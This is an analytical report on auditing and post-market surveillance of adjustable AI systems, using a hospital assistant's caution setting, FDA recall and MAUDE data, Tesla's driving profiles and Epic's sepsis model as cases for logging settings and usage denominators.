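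Testers have known about this problem for years. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* describes a 2024 test of election answers in which researchers used developer interfaces and acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the websites. States United's *AI and Elections* lists its test conditions: a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of visits to election-skeptic sites. An auditor should record test conditions in at least that much detail.

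The developer interface may be more relevant to a hospital than the website. A company that builds an assistant on Claude connects through that interface, so safeguards that exist only on the website would not protect the hospital's patients.

Developers of leading models publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests, and government bodies test some models before release. Those tests take place before a hospital has written its prompt, connected its patient records or chosen its filters, so they can't cover the combined system that patients will encounter, and someone has to test that system later.

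Developers can test the settings they sell, such as effort levels, but a single published figure may hide large differences between them. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol gave overprotective answers far more often with reasoning off than at maximum effort. A system card that reported only the maximum-effort result would be accurate but would mislead a customer who had turned reasoning off to save money. Tests for dangerous abilities have good reason to use the strongest setting, since they are meant to find the most a model can do, but reliability tests need to cover the weakest setting too.

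Common safety tests also tend to share one standard. Alloula and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others helped develop a list of 13 hazard categories for benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry group. A shared list makes models easier to compare and suits rules that no deployer should be able to change. It doesn't cover how readily an assistant should refer a question about ibuprofen, so the deployers, or the assistant's developer on their behalf, would have to set and test that standard.

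### The developer's range or each deployer's configuration

Auditing the developer's whole range of settings once takes far fewer tests than repeating the audit at every hospital. Checking 11 caution settings takes 3,289 error-free tests under the simplest plan. Running 299 tests at each of 200 hospitals takes 59,800, and a hospital that later changed its setting would need new tests. The developer also has the staff and the emergency messages that small hospitals lack, and it can fix the problems the audit finds.

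However, an audit of the range of settings can't show how deployers use it. NPL tested the police algorithm at five thresholds and found the differences between groups. Its test didn't cover the national decision to raise the threshold and then lower it again, or any checks officers made on the matches. A hospital can likewise choose a permitted setting that doesn't suit its staffing, or let nurses add untested instructions.

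The ICO's recent audits of facial recognition illustrate what auditors can find by visiting deployers. The ICO audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Compliance with data protection law was inconsistent across the five, and better for live facial recognition than for searches of stored images (Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that one force, Essex, had already paused its live system after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. England and Wales have 43 forces, and the ICO wants those it didn't visit to apply the findings themselves.

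Audits would probably work best if they tested behavior at the developer and checked configurations at the deployers. The developer's audit would establish that the assistant meets its fixed requirements at every available setting. At each hospital, the auditor would only need to confirm the model version, each dial's current and past positions, and the text the hospital had added, and to check that the server still rejects a caution value of 0.1. The hospital would also need to explain why its setting suits its patients and staff. The auditor could do most of this remotely if the developer keeps signed records.

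Auditors could then visit a random sample of hospitals. If 20 of 200 hospitals were running the system outside its certified range, visiting 20 at random would find at least one about 89% of the time. A sample that size would probably reveal a common problem, but it would miss a single badly configured hospital 90% of the time.

This division works only if the developer controls what hospitals can change. If hospitals can write any system prompt or fine-tune the model on their own messages, no audit of the developer's range covers the result, and each hospital that makes such a change would need its own behavioral tests. Limiting system prompts and fine-tuning would therefore reduce the auditing needed more than any improvement in the tests would.

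## Surveillance after approval

An audit checks a system on particular days. Post-market surveillance continues between audits and can reveal failures that no test covered. For an adjustable system, it has to establish both what went wrong and which setting was in use at the time.

### From an incident to a correction

Suppose the hospital assistant tells a patient whose face has gone numb to rest, and a nurse discovers the mistake the next morning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the US reporting rules. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. It normally has 30 days, or 5 if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. An event can be reportable even if user error contributed to it, so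 a hospital's poor choice of setting wouldn't by itself excuse the developer from reporting.

FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. The developer investigates the cause and decides on a correction, such as a software update, clearer instructions or tighter limits on the dial. FDA can class such a correction as a recall even if the product never leaves the hospital. Companies start most recalls themselves.

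European device law has similar duties. It also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, which they can detect only if they know how much people use the device. Article 72 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life, to check that it still complies. Under Article 73, they will have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone died. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. These duties will have practical effect once the high-risk rules apply, in August 2028 for medical devices. Neither article mentions settings, but a developer with data only from the default setting would struggle to show that the system still complies across the whole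 certified range.

### Recalls of AI devices

Companies have recalled roughly one in twenty AI-enabled medical devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of the 903 devices that FDA had authorized by August 2024 (4.8%). The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a rate of 5.8% for devices cleared through July 2023, which is lower than the rate for devices without AI. The three samples overlap heavily, so the rates probably differ because of the dates covered and how the researchers matched devices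 to recall records.

Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events for their 60 devices. Of the events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them for more than three years.

Devices with less clinical testing had more recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance year, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The evidence is weaker in Ren and colleagues' full model, where devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall risk (interval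 0.84 to 3.52). Neither study can show that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

Companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices (39%) with reported problems in how people used them, compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). This finding is the most relevant to adjustable systems because a badly chosen setting could count as such a problem, but the reporting codes don't identify settings.

Incident reports often gave no warning of a recall. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice in 18 European countries. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports or notices. Recall counts are also incomplete, because Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. A developer can fix an AI system through such an update without the fix appearing in the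 recall records.

### What incident reports leave out

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with an app. These aren't necessarily the worst products, because the database doesn't record how often people use a device, and the two manufacturers may report problems more diligently.

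All of the reports lack the location of the event, and 32% lack its date. 73% don't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices overall. The categories can also mislead. Two reports record a death, but in both cases the reporter had indicated that the device wasn't involved.

The standard form has three types of event: malfunction, injury and death. Babic and colleagues argue that the typical failures of AI don't fit these types well. A model may do worse because the patients it is used on have changed (covariate shift) or because the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease has changed (concept drift). In both cases the software runs exactly as before, and no single wrong answer reveals the problem.

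Staff may not recognize a wrong answer. ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who had a problem to report, but the share who were unsure suggests that voluntary reports miss many errors.

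### Monitoring performance directly

A developer can routinely measure the system's performance instead of relying on reports. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three methods that FDA is considering for generative devices: repeating the benchmarks from before approval, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for drift.

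Repeated benchmarks are good at detecting changes in the model. Innolitics has proposed running a test set every night to detect when a cloud company changes a model without notice. Every night, software could send the hospital assistant its 3,289 test messages, which cover 11 caution settings, and grade the replies. But if the test messages never change, the test can't detect a change in the patients.

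Clinicians reviewing real messages could notice such a change, but random samples contain very few serious failures. If one message in 100 describes an emergency and the assistant misses 1% of those, one message in 10,000 is a missed emergency. A nurse who reviewed 300 random messages a month would find one about every three years. A better sample would consist mainly of messages that mention worrying symptoms, with enough from each setting, including settings that few hospitals use.

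FDA has not finished its guidance on this work. It published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle in January 2025. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on October 2 that the final version had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with draft guidance on generative AI.

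FDA has also asked how to measure performance in practice, including a September 2025 request for public comment on how organizations detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI will recruit hospitals through March 2027, and the plan includes more than 12 months of data and public dashboards (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). Results are therefore unlikely before 2028.

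Someone also has to act on the results. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. One person may need to override a single answer, another to suspend the tool across a ward, and a third to decide when it is safe to use again. With a dial, staff would also have a less drastic option: they could raise the assistant's caution from 0.3 to 0.6 while the developer investigates. The hospital would first have to check that its nurses could handle the extra referrals.

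### Why incidents need a setting and a denominator

Each incident record should include the operating point at the time of the incident, which may differ from the one at the time of the report. Suppose the physiotherapy practice lowers its dial from 0.5 to 0.3 each weekend. The assistant misses an emergency on Sunday, and a receptionist reports it on Tuesday. If the form copies the current setting, the record will show 0.5 for a failure that happened at 0.3. The software should fill in this field from its log.

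Even accurate records can mislead if nobody knows how much each setting is used. For example, hospitals might report 60 missed emergencies in a year, with no record of how much they used each setting.

| Caution setting | Missed emergencies | Messages handled | Missed per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 100,000 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 800,000 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100,000 | 5 |

The incident rate per message at 0.3 is three times the rate at 0.5 or 0.8. Two-thirds of the incidents still happened at 0.5, because it is the default and handles 80% of the messages, so a developer that only counted incidents would investigate that setting first. Chance alone would produce such a large difference between the rates at 0.3 and 0.5 less than once in a thousand times. If the setting caused the difference, moving the hospitals at 0.5 down to 0.3 would raise their missed emergencies from 40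 to 120.

The developer would still have to check that the setting was the cause. Suppose most hospitals at 0.3 are busy walk-in clinics, where 3% of messages describe emergencies, compared with 1% elsewhere. The hospitals at 0.3 then missed 15 of 3,000 emergencies, those at 0.5 missed 40 of 8,000, and those at 0.8 missed 5 of 1,000. All three rates are 0.5%, so 0.3 no longer looks worse than the other settings. The right denominator for missed emergencies is the number of emergencies, and for needless referrals it is the number of routine messages.

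Counting emergencies is harder than counting messages, because someone has to identify the emergencies the assistant missed. The developer could estimate the share of messages that are emergencies at each type of hospital from reviewed samples. It could also compare the same hospital before and after it changes its setting, since the patients will usually be similar. Differences in reporting can also distort the rates. If hospitals at 0.8 have more nurses to notice and report mistakes, that setting will look worse than it is.

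MAUDE doesn't record how much each device is used. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of renal denervation reports, explains that researchers can't calculate incidence rates from it or compare the safety of two products. Adding a field for the setting would therefore not be enough. Developers would also have to report how much each setting is used.

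A setting can look safe because almost nobody has used it. If hospitals running the assistant at a setting of 0.2 receive 50 emergencies in a year and it misses none, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. Surveillance therefore can't make up for a lack of testing at rarely used settings.

### Objections to logging settings

Hospitals have reasons to resist this kind of logging. Full records would contain patients' messages, which are among the most sensitive data a hospital holds. Even a log with only times and settings could reveal business information. For example, if a hospital lowers the system's caution setting every weekend, a competitor or a journalist might infer that it is short of nurses. Hospitals' lawyers might also worry that the log would help a patient prove in court that the hospital had chosen a risky setting.

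Developers also have commercial objections. Usage figures show which features customers value, and publishing incident rates by setting could put a careful developer at a disadvantage to one that collects no data.

Most of the privacy problem has a technical solution. The developer needs only weekly counts of messages at each setting to calculate rates, so the text can stay at the hospital unless there is an incident to investigate. An independent body could combine the counts from many hospitals before anyone else sees them. Combining counts gives less protection to a small hospital that is the only one using a particular setting.

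The legal worry is harder to resolve because an injured patient may need, as evidence, the same log that could embarrass the hospital. As a partial compromise, US law gives legal protection to safety reports that hospitals prepare for certified patient safety organizations. One such organization, which ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, has gathered more than 8 million reports. The protection doesn't cover a hospital's original records, so it wouldn't normally keep the setting itself out of court.

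Under the AI Act, a developer's duty to collect performance data doesn't cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities. The exemption is understandable for the details of an investigation, but if a police force treated its face-search threshold as sensitive, the developer might never learn which setting was producing false matches.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In 2022, the US road safety regulator dealt with a setting in Tesla's Full Self-Driving that broke a fixed rule. Full Self-Driving is driver-assistance software that a human driver must supervise. Test versions let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less. From 2021, drivers could choose between profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and Tesla's description of Assertive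 mentioned rolling stops.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) met with Tesla twice in January 2022 about a function that let cars roll through stop signs. Tesla then recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by it. NHTSA didn't need an incident rate, because the law requires drivers to stop at stop signs whatever driving profile they choose. Fixed requirements like this are the easiest to enforce across a range of settings, because a regulator can act after confirming a single breach by design.

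Even after the function was removed, the software could still enter an intersection with a stop sign without stopping completely, which was one reason Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles in February 2023. Another was that the software might not adequately account for a driver's adjustment of the car's speed to above the posted limit.

In October 2025, Tesla introduced a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its Hurry profile. NHTSA responded that it was in contact with Tesla and that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. That month, the agency also opened an investigation into about 2.9 million vehicles after reports that the software had run red lights or driven in the wrong lane. By December 2025, it had counted at least 80 reported violations and had asked Tesla for more data. The investigation covers the software as a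 whole rather than a single profile.

To find out whether Mad Max is more dangerous, NHTSA would need to know which profile was in use at each violation and how many miles were driven in each profile on each type of road. NHTSA already warns that its published crash reports on driver-assistance systems aren't adjusted for how far the cars travel. The comparison would also have to account for differences between drivers, because people who choose Mad Max may supervise the car differently from people who choose Chill.

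### Epic's sepsis model

The health software company Epic sold hospitals a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and let each hospital choose the score that triggers an alert. The model did not have FDA clearance, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers published a large test.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. At a threshold of 6, it caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and triggered alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model, as hospitals need to do before using it. Epic had a point, since a lower threshold would have caught more cases. But it would also have produced more alerts, and the researchers found that the model's scores were poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without it.

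Results varied widely between hospitals. John Cull and colleagues reported in 2023 that at another health system, with a threshold of 5, the model detected 86% of sepsis cases and correctly left 81% of other patients unflagged. In Michigan, with a threshold of 6, the figures were 33% and 83%. Lowering the threshold by one point is unlikely to raise detection that much while barely changing the false alarm rate, so most of the difference probably comes from the patients and from how each study defined and timed sepsis. A national record of each hospital's threshold would therefore not be enough to predict how the model performs at a new hospital.

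An alert is of little use after a doctor has noticed the illness. In a 2024 study at Michigan, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and deployers cannot raise that figure by changing the threshold.

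In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This could reduce the differences between hospitals, but each hospital would then have its own model as well as its own threshold, and incident records would have to identify both.

A suitable threshold can also become unsuitable. Wong and colleagues compared alerts at 24 hospitals before and after their first COVID-19 patients arrived in 2020. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, although nobody had changed the threshold and the software was working as designed. The total number of alerts rose by only 43%, because the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so a simple count would have understated the change. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April.

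### Whether monitoring could replace some evidence before approval

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about generative devices and rely more on monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this when questions remained about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant in practice.

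Innolitics argues strongly for requiring less testing before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterward. A study before approval tests one version of a model on one group of patients, often months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues after the model and the patients change, and it can catch failures that nobody predicted, such as the pandemic alerts, which no earlier study could have included. Innolitics advises device developers, who would save money, but its argument doesn't depend on those savings.

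Adjustable systems strengthen the case for surveillance in one respect. After approval, a developer can find out which settings hospitals use and how they combine them with their own staffing, which it could only guess beforehand.

The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose the assistant is allowed to miss at most 1% of emergencies but misses 3% at one setting, and the developer investigates if it sees nine or more misses in 400 emergencies. This rule would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and it would detect the 3% rate about 85% of the time. Over those 400 emergencies, the assistant would miss about 12, which is 8 more than it would at the 1% limit. If hospitals reported only half of the misses, the chance of detection would fall to about 15%.

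Evidence before approval is already thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials and found studies of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission for only three. Many devices carry little risk and don't need such trials, but FDA still has limited room to accept less evidence before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterward. That monitoring isn't fully in place yet, and recalls can stay open for years.

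It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter notes that FDA asks how to divide the responsibility among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. A developer that monitors its own product has a financial reason to interpret an ambiguous signal in the product's favor.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the developer supplies confirming data. This would reverse the usual incentive, because a developer that collected no data would lose its permission to sell.

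For the hospital assistant, FDA could start with a time-limited approval for settings from 0.4 to 0.6 and widen the range as evidence accumulates. Data from those settings wouldn't show how the assistant behaves at 0.3, so the developer would have to run it at 0.3 in the background, with its answers hidden, and have clinicians compare those answers with what the patients needed. Waiting until after approval for some of the evidence is easier to defend for needless referrals, which are common and which nurses notice quickly, than for missed emergencies. A developer should have to show before approval that missed emergencies are rare at every setting it offers.
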